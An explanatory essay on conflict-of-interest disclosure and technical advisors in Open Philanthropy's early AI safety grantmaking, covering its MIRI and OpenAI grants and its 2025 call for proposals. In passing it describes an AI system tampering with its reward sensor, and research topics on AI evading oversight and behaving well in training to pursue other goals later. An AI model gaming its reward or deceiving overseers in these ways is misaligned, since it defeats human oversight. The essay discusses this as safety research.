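# Technical advisors and conflict-of-interest disclosure in early AI safety grantmaking

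## Who funded early AI safety research and why they needed outside judgement

AI safety research is technical work on keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether by accident or through deliberate misuse. Before 2015, a few small nonprofits and university institutes did most of it. Two larger sources of money appeared that year: the Future of Life Institute, spending a donation from Elon Musk, and Open Philanthropy, spending the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's leaders were not machine learning researchers, and they said openly that nontechnical staff should not pick technical projects on their own. They consulted technical advisors, who were researchers outside the grantmaking staff, on the quality and relevance of technical work. The field was small enough that an advisor might well know the applicants or be an applicant too.

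### The field as a donor found it

Open Philanthropy's 2015 cause report *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists five organisations working on the problem. Three were so new that Open Philanthropy had no budget figures for them. The other two were the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, with about $1 million a year, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that did mathematical research on AI safety and took in $1,237,557 in 2014.

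In 2015, donors to AI safety had very little of the evidence that a donor to malaria research can use to judge a scientist, such as her journal publications, past grants and whether her last drug worked. The field had no established journal of its own, and its first formal call for proposals came that year, from the Future of Life Institute. Researchers also did not agree on what to study. MIRI's work relied on formal logic and formal philosophy far more than most machine learning did. The Future of Life Institute's suggested topics ranged from proving that software meets its specification to liability law and labour-market forecasting, and Open Philanthropy's staff called the list "very broad, and open to multiple possible interpretations".

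Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and led it for many years, explained one of the technical problems to lay readers in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2016 essay that shares its main title with the 2015 report. A reinforcement learning system, he wrote, learns to raise a numerical reward, such as the score in a video game. A capable enough system might find that it can raise the number more easily by tampering with the sensor that reports it. Tampering is formally a correct solution, and it might not show up in testing. Most people can follow this worry, but judging whether a given proposal would help solve the problem takes someone who knows how such systems work, and in 2016 even an expert had no dangerous system to try the proposal on.

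People also disagreed about the size of the risk. Karnofsky thought there was at least a 10% chance that "transformative AI", his term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. He also thought it quite plausible that such AI was more than a century away, and he had heard widely differing opinions about the danger of a catastrophic accident. A funder could wait decades and still not know whether a grant made in 2015 had achieved anything.

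In the months before that essay, Open Philanthropy's staff asked for 35 conversations with AI and machine learning researchers they did not already know well, and got 25. About three quarters of these were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs. Most of the researchers did not seem to have spent much time on the question of risk, and a few well-known people whom the staff expected to be hostile declined to talk. The existing safety organisations, most of them connected to effective altruism (a movement of people who try to do the most good with their money and careers), employed few people with much experience of mainstream machine learning. So a donor could find few people who both knew the methods and had thought hard about the danger.

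### The funders and their money

The Future of Life Institute is a research and outreach organisation, founded in 2014 and at first run by volunteers in Boston. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, which Musk attended. On 15 January the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge announced that Musk was giving $10 million for a research grants programme that the institute would run (CSER, 2015). The institute planned to spend about $6 million in a first round, which drew nearly 300 applicants. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports that on 1 July the institute named 37 teams, which were to share about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy, and kept the remaining $4 million of Musk's programme for later. An archived Wikipedia entry, *Future of Life Institute*, gives a slightly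 lower total for 2015, $6.5 million, and lists a second round of $2 million in 2018.

Open Philanthropy began as GiveWell Labs, a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell. It was called the Open Philanthropy Project in its early years and has been called Coefficient Giving since 2025. Its money came mainly from Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Tuna. In March 2015 its staff named risks from AI a priority within their work on global catastrophes, and in August they granted the Future of Life Institute $1,186,000 to enlarge the first round of grants funded by Musk.

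Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that the odd figure was the amount the institute needed to fund every proposal its review panel had rated among the strongest. It added about a fifth to the $6 million of Musk's money planned for the round. The grant also eased a constraint on Musk's donation, which had to be spent evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, so any project lasting only one or two years would have left part of it unspent.

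The next year brought a larger commitment, though mostly of time. In May 2016, Karnofsky announced that AI risk would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy, which was devoting more senior staff hours to it than to its other focus areas. He was not sure that he would find very large grants to make. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen recall that there were few obvious things to fund, so Open Philanthropy supported academic research, new institutions and training, and backed grantees who disagreed with one another about both the risks and the remedies. Funding a range of approaches is reasonable when it is unclear which one is right, but it still takes technical judgement to tell good work from bad within each approach.

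### How a grant moved through Open Philanthropy

In *Our Grantmaking So Far* (2016), Helen Toner described the Open Philanthropy grantmaking process that she managed. Each possible grant had a grant investigator, a staff member who examined it and made the case for or against it. The investigator first found out what the money would pay for, who else might provide it and what could go wrong. If the idea still looked good, the investigator asked colleagues for permission to express "strong interest" to the applicant. This early check kept applicants from spending weeks on proposals that Open Philanthropy would never fund. The investigator then settled the details and sought final signoff from senior programme staff or the leadership. Sometimes another staff member questioned the case intensively, but the grant did not need that person's approval. Karnofsky wrote in *Projects, People and Processes*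 (2017) that, by June 2017, he and Tuna were the people giving final signoff.

From mid-2015, Open Philanthropy made most of its grants by recommending them to a donor-advised fund, an account at a separate charity that has final legal authority over where the money goes. In practice, Open Philanthropy made the decisions. It later reported that its outside partners had paid over 99.5% of more than 3,500 recommended grants, and that grantees themselves had asked to cancel most of the others.

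Toner did not describe a separate stage for technical advice. An advisor's opinion could inform a decision through the investigator's case or through conversation with the senior staff who approved it. Karnofsky consulted advisors directly on how soon transformative AI might arrive. For the Future of Life Institute grant, the programme officer reviewed the first-round applications with help from one technical advisor, and other staff read some of them. The staff then concluded that $6 million would leave several promising proposals unfunded.

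Open Philanthropy might then publish a page about the grant. Karnofsky (2016) explained in *Hits-based giving*, an essay Open Philanthropy published that April, that investigators argued for grants in internal write-ups, which other staff turned into public text once decision-makers had approved the basic idea. He wanted to separate the two jobs because he feared that investigators would otherwise avoid grants that were hard to defend in print. Grantees could also review a page before publication, as the Future of Life Institute's staff did. Toner added in an update that by March 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer wrote in detail about every grant. A grant page is therefore a later account of the case, often written by someone other than the investigator who argued for it. Any doubts an advisor had may have shaped the internal write-up without appearing on the page.

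### Choosing experts without expertise

Donors who hire an advisor face a similar problem in choosing one, because someone who cannot judge a paper on reinforcement learning cannot easily tell who is good at judging such papers.

Karnofsky discussed a general version of this in 2017, writing about philanthropy as a whole and mainly about foundations' own programme officers. He observed that donors know less than their programme officers, who know less than the organisations they assess. If donors insist on evaluating every project themselves, staff tend to bring them projects that are easy to justify. If donors set up a panel that scores proposals against fixed criteria, as the US National Institutes of Health does, they depend less on any one person and reduce the risk from conflicts of interest. But applicants learn to write for the criteria, and averaging many scores leaves little room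 for unusual bets. Karnofsky preferred to find trusted people and defer to them. He acknowledged that this depends entirely on picking the right people, and that he knew of no quick and reliable way to do it. The only good test his team had found was to work with a person for an extended period. The awkward result is that by the time a funder has good grounds to trust an advisor, the two already have a relationship.

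Open Philanthropy's partial remedy was what its staff called the 50/40/10 rule. Senior staff had to understand and support at least half of a programme officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40%, they had to be able to imagine supporting the grants if they knew more, and up to 10% could go ahead without meeting either standard. The half that senior staff understood was meant to justify their trust in the rest. I expect this kind of check to be weaker for technical AI research than for, say, farm animal welfare, because a generalist can test things such as whether the budget is sensible or whether another donor would pay, but these reveal little about whether the mathematics is any good.

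The usual substitutes for direct judgement were also weak. A chair in machine learning showed skill in the field, but most of the researchers in those 25 conversations had hardly considered the risks. Nobody had a track record of reducing the danger, because it did not yet exist. A donor can check whether several experts agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence if they all talk to each other. Karnofsky counted this among his reservations about the whole cause. He saw a risk that Open Philanthropy was in an "echo chamber", with its closest technical advisors and the effective altruism community reinforcing its views.

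The first large grant involved close ties between funder and applicants. Open Philanthropy disclosed that five applicants in the Future of Life Institute's round worked or had worked with the Future of Humanity Institute, where an analyst who took part in the grant decision was a research associate. Two proposals came from MIRI, whose former executive director had become an analyst at GiveWell. One applicant was a friend of several staff members and a paid scientific advisor to Open Philanthropy. None of this establishes that these ties affected any funding. The Future of Life Institute's panel made the recommendations, though Open Philanthropy's representatives attended its final meeting.

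An advisor's ties to AI safety organisations could also count as a qualification. When Karnofsky argued in 2016 that Open Philanthropy was unusually well placed to work on AI risk, he cited Daniel Dewey's connections. Dewey had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute and had been a research associate at MIRI. In a field with five organisations, people with enough experience to be worth consulting also had former colleagues among the applicants.

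### Conflict of interest, disclosure and recusal

A conflict of interest is a private tie or stake that could influence an official judgement, or could reasonably seem to. Suppose a school board is choosing a firm to replace the school's roof, and one member's brother runs a firm that could do the work. She has a conflict as soon as he bids, even if his firm is the best and she would have picked it anyway. Telling the rest of the board about the tie is disclosure, and the disclosure is public if the board prints it in minutes that parents can read. Leaving the room while the others discuss the bids and vote is recusal.

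If she is the only member who knows anything about roofs, her recusal removes that knowledge along with the possible bias.

In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky argued that a small number of enormous successes may account for most of what a philanthropist achieves, much as a few companies make most of a venture capital fund's returns. He wrote that he had become friends, and shared a house, with people who had similar interests. If he asked these friends not to advise him or seek grants, he would shut out some of the people whose opinions he valued most, and the loss could be very large if one of them had the rare great idea. Open Philanthropy would instead disclose relevant ties to decision-makers, look hard for opposing views, and try to have key staff understand the most important issues for themselves. Staff would also ask how a relationship might be distorting their view, and seek input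 from colleagues who had no such relationship.

This is a fairly convincing argument against a blanket ban, but it is weaker against a narrower rule under which the friend supplies information and somebody else weighs it. Under such a rule, the board can ask its roofing expert what to look for before she leaves the room. Rare, huge successes are also a reason to guard against favoritism, since a funder who passes over the best project because a friend's looked better loses just as much. Two of the safeguards also depend on expertise that was already scarce. Staff without a technical background can learn only so much of the technical case, and a colleague with no ties to a very small field will often know less about it. Karnofsky accepted that, even after every precaution, some grants would have strong support from many of his and his colleagues' friends but draw little interest from anyone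 outside their circles. He thought Open Philanthropy should be willing to recommend them.

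## Who the technical advisors were and what they were asked to do

When Open Philanthropy explained its 2016 grant to MIRI, it named four technical advisors: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. None of them was a professor, and a government science agency would consider the panel junior. In June 2016, when the four published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with two colleagues, Steinhardt was a doctoral student at Stanford, Christiano was a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and Amodei and Olah were researchers at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. By March 2017, Amodei and Christiano were both at OpenAI, then a young nonprofit AI lab.

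### How they came to advise

Amodei first advised on biology. In a January 2014 account of GiveWell's early look at funding scientific research, Karnofsky called Amodei the most helpful person in that work (GiveWell 2014). Amodei recommended reading and put Karnofsky in touch with people. He was then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford Medical School, where he studied proteomics (the large-scale study of proteins), and had written his doctoral thesis in neuroscience. He had long supported GiveWell and had written a guest post for its blog in 2009. He and Karnofsky had been housemates since GiveWell moved to San Francisco.

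By 2015 he was reviewing AI safety proposals for Open Philanthropy and had expertise in machine learning. He met Karnofsky's test of a long working relationship, but most of that work had been in a different field, and Karnofsky had come to trust him before they worked together on AI risk.

A reader cannot tell from the title alone whether an advisor was an employee, a paid consultant or a friend who took phone calls. Later in 2014, GiveWell wrote that it had assembled a small team of "junior scientific advisors" to work with Karnofsky on science funding. In *Exploring life sciences funding*, GiveWell described the generalist advisors it wanted as deeply experienced scientists who would work part-time, with hours that varied widely from week to week. Open Philanthropy also gave the title "Scientific Advisor" to full-time staff, including Chris Somerville, who had been a professor at three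 universities and led much of its science work. In 2017 Open Philanthropy called Amodei a technical advisor in one document and a scientific advisor in another.

It is also hard to tell who was paid. GiveWell called Amodei's early role "informal", which suggests he was unpaid but does not settle it. Open Philanthropy did pay at least one scientific advisor, since its disclosures for the 2015 Future of Life Institute grant mention a paid advisor among the applicants. When it named Amodei, Christiano and Steinhardt as advisors in two documents in the spring of 2017, it did not list any fees or explain how it had recruited them. Pay would matter because it gives an advisor some reason to please the funder, though a funder can also impose conflict-of-interest rules more easily on a contractor than on a friend helping unpaid.

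One of those documents, Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), discloses that Amodei and Christiano lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The other two advisors had looser known ties. In 2016, Steinhardt organised a workshop at a major machine learning conference with money from the Future of Life Institute's grants round, which Open Philanthropy had helped fund. Olah helped fund a prize for clear explanations of machine learning, to which Open Philanthropy contributed $25,000 in March 2017, according to its *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* (2017).

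Karnofsky had consulted technically trained friends about AI for years, with mixed results. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he recalled an objection he had developed to MIRI's arguments around 2011. MIRI seemed to assume that future AI would be an "agent", which pursues goals by acting in the world, when people might instead build a "tool", which only gives them information. Friends who worked in technical fields and had no connection with MIRI's supporters often found this objection intuitive, and he came to think it might explain why experts ignored MIRI. He lost confidence in it after the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014 and he saw no AI researchers criticise the book on these grounds. Karnofsky had treated his friends' reactions as a sign of what the experts thought, but intelligent people in neighbouring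 fields can find an argument intuitive without having tested it.

By 2016 Karnofsky knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about the issues than Bostrom or the staff of MIRI. This made MIRI especially awkward to assess, because the people who had thought hardest about the danger were largely the ones under review. Of the four advisors, Christiano came closest to matching them, and Open Philanthropy wrote that he had been thinking about the relevant topics the longest. He had also collaborated with MIRI, so Open Philanthropy asked to see papers by newer MIRI researchers, partly to avoid having its advisors assess work that Christiano had helped to write.

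### Judging papers and proposals

The four advisors did several quite different jobs, and the distinction matters because a person can be very good at one and no better than a thoughtful outsider at another.

The most familiar task was judging finished work. In the 2016 review of MIRI, two of the four advisors read each of four papers in detail, much as journal referees would. Open Philanthropy then asked them how much work the papers, taken together, represented for a group like MIRI, which journals seldom ask. A donor needs to know this when deciding whether to pay for more researchers, and someone who has read only one of the papers cannot judge it.

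Amodei also judged proposals, which is harder because the work has not been done yet. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that, on the institute's 2015 review panel, he argued for 11 proposals to advance to the second round, and 10 did. Four of those received grants and the panel rejected four. Open Philanthropy's notes did not show whether the panel had rejected the other two or the applicants had already withdrawn. Its staff believed, but were not certain, that the 10 would not have reached the second round without his support. If they were right, four of the 37 funded projects reached that round only because he supported them.

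Open Philanthropy took the four grants as a sign that Amodei's presence had probably been beneficial. I think they are much better evidence of his influence than of any benefit. Other panellists came to agree with him about four projects, possibly after hearing him argue for them, but the grants are little evidence of how the research turned out. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had no confident sense of the projects' likely impact.

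The advisors also knew the applicants well enough to hear their complaints. Some applicants were confused by the rules on indirect costs, the overheads that a university adds to a research budget. Others worried about who sat on the panel, or about the decision to fund more projects with smaller grants. The advisors told Howie Lempel, then Open Philanthropy's programme officer for global catastrophic risks, and he passed the useful parts on to the institute. An official reviewer with no friends in the field would probably not have heard these complaints, because applicants rarely complain to the people who will score them.

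### Ranking research directions

For the MIRI review, Open Philanthropy asked its own technical advisors about both the progress MIRI had made and the relevance of its research, meaning how much the research would reduce the danger from advanced AI if it succeeded. These are separate questions, since a theorem can be correct and difficult without being worth working on. Open Philanthropy also commissioned eight academics as external reviewers, mainly to help assess MIRI's progress.

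This division of labour was sensible, since a logician who has never considered the danger has no particular insight into what would reduce it. But it left the advisors and a few staff members to judge whether the research was relevant. The advisors generally did not think that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial, and low relevance was one of Open Philanthropy's two technical reasons for declining to give MIRI $1.5 million a year. Open Philanthropy called this part of its assessment especially tentative, and some advisors thought versions of the research could be quite valuable.

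Open Philanthropy considered its advisors' views on where safety research should happen in the same decision. One argument for funding MIRI was that it would attract new researchers without drawing many away from places where they would do more good, such as top AI labs. Open Philanthropy explained that it and its advisors had an intuition that safety research is most promising when closely tied to cutting-edge capabilities research (work on making AI systems more capable). It added that it remained to be seen what safety work the labs would produce.

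Some of the advisors worked at such labs, which may have led them to overrate labs. Or they may have taken those jobs because they already believed safety research belonged there. The public documents don't show which explanation is right. Either way, four researchers who mostly shared a background in machine learning were unlikely to make a strong case for keeping safety research away from that field.

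### Naming the organisations that mattered

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI. It wanted a close relationship with a lab that was explicitly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It judged that OpenAI and DeepMind, a London lab owned by Google, best fitted this description, a judgement it said was "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". It thought a third company, Vicarious, might also qualify, but staff could not be confident because Vicarious published so little about its research.

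Two of the four advisors worked at OpenAI, as Open Philanthropy disclosed at the end of the same document. This gave them a clear conflict of interest when advising on which labs were important. I doubt the conflict changed this answer. In 2017 many machine learning researchers with no stake would have put both labs on a short list, and both are still among the leading developers.

Once Open Philanthropy had decided to get close to a leading lab, and its advisors had helped it settle on two, OpenAI was the natural recipient because it was the only one of the two with much use for a philanthropist's money. In a December 2017 talk, transcribed in GiveWell (2018), Karnofsky said that a philanthropist often has little to offer a company like Google. He described OpenAI as a nonprofit that otherwise closely resembled an industry lab.

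The advisors did not pick the grantee. OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had proposed the larger partnership in response. Open Philanthropy also spoke to other AI labs and safety organisations before deciding.

Open Philanthropy also discussed the grant with its technical advisors, but did not say which ones. I would worry more about a conflict of interest in those discussions, because an outsider could check from published papers whether OpenAI was a leading lab, but could not so easily judge whether a seat on its board and regular contact with its staff were worth $30 million.

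### Vouching for other experts

Papers leave out much of what a funder wants to know about a researcher. In the same talk, published by GiveWell, Karnofsky said that the case for a grant often comes down to whether the people involved are good. He preferred to find out by knowing everyone in a field and hearing what they all say about each other. He was describing grants in general, and his example was a criminal justice group in Florida. But the method suits a small technical field even better, since a funder who cannot follow the mathematics can still ask several mathematicians whom they admire.

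Amodei's introductions to scientists in 2014 were a mild form of this, since each one implied that the person was worth Karnofsky's time. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) describes a more consequential case, involving a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years. The year before, Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations about its research. It increased its support partly because a machine learning researcher whom at least one close advisor rated as outstanding had reviewed some of MIRI's newer work very positively. The wider field also thought highly of this reviewer, so Open Philanthropy was not relying on the advisor's word alone.

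Open Philanthropy's staff gave weight to a stranger's opinion partly because someone they trusted had vouched for the stranger. Each extra step like this adds a chance of error, but most people choose a surgeon the same way, and I see no obvious alternative for a funder in this position. Here the vouching helped a group whose research the advisors had mostly been unenthusiastic about, which is some evidence that the advisors could recognise talent in people who disagreed with them.

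### Who on staff could check the advice

Daniel Dewey was the staff member best placed to argue with the advisors. He had helped the Future of Life Institute run its 2015 grants round, and Karnofsky contracted him that year to map the whole field. Dewey then joined Open Philanthropy as its programme officer for AI risk. For the MIRI grant, he spent about 100 hours trying to understand the group's research agenda and its relevance to safer AI. He also talked with MIRI's staff many times. He and Christiano heard in person, and reviewed, a new result that MIRI had not written up and wanted to keep confidential.

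The grant investigator was Nick Beckstead, who worked on science funding and had a doctorate in philosophy. He looked into MIRI's management, staffing and budget. He, Dewey and Karnofsky then spent a day discussing the research with the advisors. Open Philanthropy still wrote afterward that it was not confident it fully understood MIRI's work. Dewey could usefully ask the advisors why they disagreed and notice when an answer was weak, but 100 hours of study by one person does not amount to a second expert opinion on four papers of unfamiliar mathematics.

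In April 2019, *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research* (Levine, 2019) announced Catherine Olsson as a senior programme associate on AI risk. Ajeya Cotra, who took over technical safety grants in November 2022, later recounted that by around 2020 or 2021 Beckstead was running a team of three with Dewey and Olsson, plus half of Asya Bergal's time. According to Cotra, Beckstead, Dewey and Olsson all left for other roles in 2021. For a while nobody was in overall charge, so Karnofsky handled the larger grants and Bergal the smaller ones.

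Cotra spent her first few months assessing researchers who had lost funding when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its charitable fund collapsed. In 2023 she was still the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on funding technical safety research. She estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million in such grants in 2022, and by October 2023 she had recommended a similar amount for that year.

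Cotra said that after the FTX cases she spent much of her time maintaining and renewing existing grants and assessing opportunities that existing advisors had referred to her. She held off on open calls for applications because she could not have kept up with the replies. In *New roles on my team*, she added that her team had not had time to get to know academics who might work on safety, and she guessed that it covered its field considerably worse than at least two of Open Philanthropy's other teams covered theirs.

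I think this matters more than the shortage of people to check the advisors' reasoning. Staff who dislike a proposal can overrule the advisor who assessed it, but they can't overrule an advisor about an applicant they have never heard of. With no open call for technical research, someone none of the advisors knew had a much harder time getting Cotra's attention, even if the advisors made every referral in good faith.

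Peter Favaloro, who also makes technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, later agreed that a lack of grantmaking capacity had held back its giving, partly because it had trouble hiring technical grantmakers. But he said that when the staff tried to find out what they were missing, they were somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. If there were so few, a larger staff would have helped less than the complaints about capacity suggest, though good projects may be hard to find because nobody has had time to cultivate them.

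### The 2025 request for proposals

In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* invited anyone with an idea for technical safety research to send in 300 words, so researchers no longer needed an introduction to be considered. It promised a reply within about two weeks and offered roughly $40 million over five months. Applicants could ask for anything from credits for running experiments on commercial AI models to money to start a new organisation.

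The advisors now helped decide what applicants should propose. Open Philanthropy drew up a list of 21 research areas in consultation with its technical advisors and gave priority to applications that fell within them. It starred eight areas it was especially eager to fund, including "control evaluations", which test whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to evade their oversight, and experiments on whether a model might behave well in training to pursue other goals later. It marked three areas as facing a high bar and advised anyone choosing between several areas to avoid them: language models with more transparent designs, conceptual work on the risks, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems.

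Publishing a list of favoured topics is another way to rank research directions, but it happens before proposals arrive. Its advantage over a private ranking is that applicants can see it and critics can dispute it. It probably also has more influence, because a researcher who reads the list before applying may drop an idea that no advisor will ever see. In 2016, by contrast, the advisors told Open Philanthropy what they thought of research that MIRI had already chosen.

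Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the list was biased towards areas its grant evaluators knew and was not meant to rank the most important directions for the whole field. It also expected to fund some work outside the 21 areas. It credited its technical advisors with helping to draw up the list but did not name them there, although it had named the four who reviewed MIRI's papers. From the credit alone, an applicant could not tell whether any of the advisors who helped with the list worked in a starred area.

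## How Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research in 2016

Open Philanthropy disclosed much more about how it decided on its 2016 grant to MIRI than about how it chose its 2025 list of research areas. No early AI safety grant shows more clearly how a funder used technical advice to decide how much to give. Open Philanthropy named its advisors, described the procedure and published nine of the reviews. It also posted forecasts that MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, had made before the reviewers began.

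### Choosing the work

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. All five belonged to Agent Foundations, MIRI's agenda for building a mathematical theory of reliable reasoning, and four dealt with what MIRI calls logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory works well for uncertainty about facts, such as whether it will rain, but poorly for uncertainty about mathematics. For example, a digit of pi too distant for anyone ever to compute either is a 7 or isn't, so the standard theory gives a probability of one or zero, even though a sensible person would bet as if it were about one in ten.

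"Inductive Coherence", by Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues, describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements while respecting the logical relations between them. For instance, the probabilities of two mutually exclusive claims never sum to more than one. "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor, is about learning from patterns when the answers come late. A system that has seen many digits of pi should come to assign equal probability to a distant digit being a 5 or a 3, even though it learns each answer only when a slow computation finishes. Vadim Kosoy contributed an unfinished draft on "optimal predictors". The newest result, logical induction, combined the advantages of Garrabrant's two papers, but MIRI had not yet written it up.

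The remaining paper, "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, concerns software that rewrites itself. Suppose a program will install a new version only after proving it safe. The new version will check its own successor in the same way, so the old one has to prove that the new one's proofs will be reliable. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent logical system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, which seems to rule this out. Fallenstein and Kumar instead gave a version with ten updates ahead of it slightly stronger mathematical assumptions than a version with nine, and so on down, so that each version can prove the next one's proofs reliable. They also wrote code that produces the required proofs in HOL, a formal logic that proof-checking software uses.

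Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that leaned towards newer staff, so these five pieces were not simply MIRI's best work. It wanted to exclude Christiano's collaborations and to learn what one more hire would add.

Open Philanthropy thus left out papers instead of recusing Christiano, whose knowledge it would have lost. This removed only the narrowest conflict, that of reviewing his own work. He still had to judge an agenda he had contributed to and people he had worked with. He and Dewey, who also had past ties to MIRI, were the only reviewers of the confidential result, logical induction, which MIRI thought more impressive than its older work.

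There is little sign that these ties helped MIRI. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would remain substantially uncertain about logical induction until it could read a finished paper, and it turned down the larger grant.

### The "grain of truth" paper

The sample may also have lacked the paper most likely to impress an academic. Nate Soares's *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016) reproduces an email that he sent to Beckstead, the grant investigator, before the reviews. Soares had counted Garrabrant's two papers as a single result, so his own list of five also included "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem", by Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein. He estimated at least a 40% chance that an external reviewer would call that paper good, higher than for any paper in the sample.

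The problem comes from game theory. Players can learn to predict one another if each starts by giving a nonzero probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategy the other is using. This is hard when the players are equally sophisticated, because each must be able to model an opponent who is also modeling it. The paper describes a large class of strategies for which the condition holds.

Soares later wrote, in a public discussion of the review, that MIRI had submitted this paper and that Open Philanthropy had passed over it because it did not meet other criteria, which he did not list. Christiano's involvement could have been one of them, but the reason could equally have had nothing to do with him. Although Christiano was not an author of this paper, he had written an earlier one on the same mathematics with Fallenstein and Taylor, and Soares credits the two papers together with solving the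 problem.

By Soares's count, MIRI produced ten papers directly related to its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016, so a rule that excluded even one or two could considerably change the review. Any harm would have been to the assessment of MIRI's technical skill, since even a prize-winning theorem would not have answered the advisors' doubts about whether the whole agenda made AI safer.

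### Separate questions for advisors and academics

Before sending out the papers, Beckstead explained the division of labour to Soares. He wanted the external reviewers to say whether the arguments were reasonable, how new the results were, how hard they had been to get, and what they added to the understanding of "reasoning under deductive limitations", meaning reasoning by someone who cannot work out everything that follows from what they know. He did not ask them about AI risk. The advisors were to judge how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda, leaving aside whether the agenda was any good, and then how useful more work of the same kind would be in addressing that risk.

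Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains the questionnaires. Each external reviewer had to estimate how hard it would be for someone else to derive similar results. Open Philanthropy suggested a scale from about one month of work by a graduate student to six months of work by a handful of specialists. The advisors had to identify the obstacle to safe AI that MIRI was trying to overcome, say whether they thought it was real, and compare the paper with other ways of overcoming it. Their comments on technical difficulty were optional.

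Both advisors who reviewed the theorem-proving paper wrote that they were not well qualified to judge its technical merit, whereas its external reviewer clearly was. One question in Open Philanthropy's questionnaire for the advisors was not entirely neutral. It asked how the work might prove relevant or irrelevant to "the safety of future ML [machine learning] systems". Soares did not expect advanced AI to run on formal logic either, but he hoped that basic research could influence which kind of system came first, and the question gave the advisors little reason to consider that possibility.

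### Counting the reviews

Open Philanthropy wrote that it had commissioned seven computer science professors and one graduate student as reviewers. It also wrote that two external reviewers had read each of three papers, and that only one had read the theorem-proving paper because people with the right background were hard to find. These figures do not quite match, since they give eight reviewers but only seven reviews.

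The published collection contains five external reviews, one of the theorem-proving paper and two of each of Garrabrant's papers. Open Philanthropy released only reviews of finished papers, so the two reviews of Kosoy's draft stayed private. That makes seven reviews from eight reviewers, and MIRI (2016) also counts seven professors and one graduate student. Perhaps two people wrote one review together, or someone agreed to write a review and never delivered it, but neither explanation would change the verdicts.

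The missing advisor reviews matter more. Two advisors read each paper, so there should be six reviews of the three finished ones, but Open Philanthropy published four. Three of the four advisors had agreed to publication, so the two missing reviews, one of each of Garrabrant's papers, presumably came from the fourth. These papers did worst, and readers can see only one advisor's opinion of each, without knowing whether the fourth advisor's was more or less favorable.

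### What the reviewers wrote

The theorem-proving paper did best. Its external reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, and thought Fallenstein and Kumar had probably spent less than a year of combined work on it. The reviewer called the results "an important milestone" but noted that the authors had not tried their method on any actual self-updating program and did not seem to have built the proof checker that such a program would need.

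One advisor thought the paper was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but still rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research. They expected future AI systems to rely mostly on rules of thumb and to use logic only where it helped, so problems about systems that trust one another's proofs would rarely come up. The second advisor shared some of that scepticism but found the paper about as promising as other safety proposals, such as those submitted to the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy had asked about skill and relevance separately to find out whether work rated highly for skill would also be rated highly for relevance, and this paper was not.

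"Inductive Coherence" was less well received. One external reviewer said the method's running time grows double-exponentially, making it hopeless for practical use. They also suspected that anyone who stopped the calculation early would have no way to tell how close they were to the final answer. This reviewer disclosed that they were working on a neighbouring topic, which they found more interesting. They had also glanced at two or three other MIRI papers and thought the researchers clever but lacking in "computer science sensibilities", a judgement they said to take with a huge grain of salt. The other external reviewer was "not extremely impressed" and wanted natural examples in which the new method beat the old ones.

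The advisor's objection to "Inductive Coherence" was about safety. "Inductive Coherence" proves what a system would eventually believe, given unlimited time. Until then, the system could be certain of something false without breaking the guarantee. A real machine has to act after a finite amount of thought, and the advisor wanted to know whether its beliefs would be reasonable when it acted. The advisor also thought it "very possible" that they had misjudged the result.

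The paper on delayed answers fared worst. One external reviewer found several problems in the main proof, but suspected that the authors could repair it with considerable effort. This reviewer thought a postdoctoral researcher or junior professor could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and write them up correctly in a month or two. The other thought any competent graduate student could derive the results in a day or two. Open Philanthropy had asked for these estimates to compare MIRI's output with a normal researcher's, but the two reviewers' estimates differed by roughly a factor of ten.

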